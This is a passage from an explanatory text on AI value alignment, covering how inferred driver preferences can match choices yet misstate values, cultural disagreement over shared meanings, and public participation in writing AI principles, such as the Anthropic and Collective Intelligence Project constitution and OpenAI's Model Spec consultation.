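Those figures are probably optimistic for real demonstrations, because the researchers gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy instead of a limited set of recorded trips. The driving test also showed that a model can predict a person's choices well and still get their values wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two-thirds to speed. The algorithm inferred 15%, 40% and 45%. Fast roads in the simulation also tended to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. If the city later built a fast road that wasted fuel, a car with the inferred weights might avoid it when the driver would take it.

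The assumption of shared meanings may be the larger problem for the town's three customs. People who take a fallen person's arm at once and people who ask first may value respect equally but disagree about what it involves. A method that gives the word one meaning for everybody would have to model this disagreement as a difference in how much they value respect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, where developers are most likely to need such a method. Even after the method has found the groups, somebody still has to decide which group's policy the robot should follow in a shared aisle.

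### Asking the public for principles

A developer can also put the disagreement to the public. DeepMind (2020) suggested that voting and broad deliberation could give the principles behind AI systems widespread legitimacy, because these methods treat people as equals. AI companies have since tried versions of this.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and used it to train a model by the Constitutional AI method described earlier. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and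 performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

Coyne notes that in this arrangement the model extends the judgement of a representative group rather than that of the designers. The public chose principles, though, rather than demonstrating behaviour. This avoids the gap between what Ben does and what he thinks is right, since he can vote for a rule he often breaks.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank different answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages but did not adopt other proposed changes. Because the company decided which changes to make, the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority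 over the document.

Asking about specific answers, as OpenAI did, can reveal disagreements that a vote on general principles would not. All three groups in the town could vote for "help people who have fallen, and respect their wishes" without settling whether the robot should take the person's arm.
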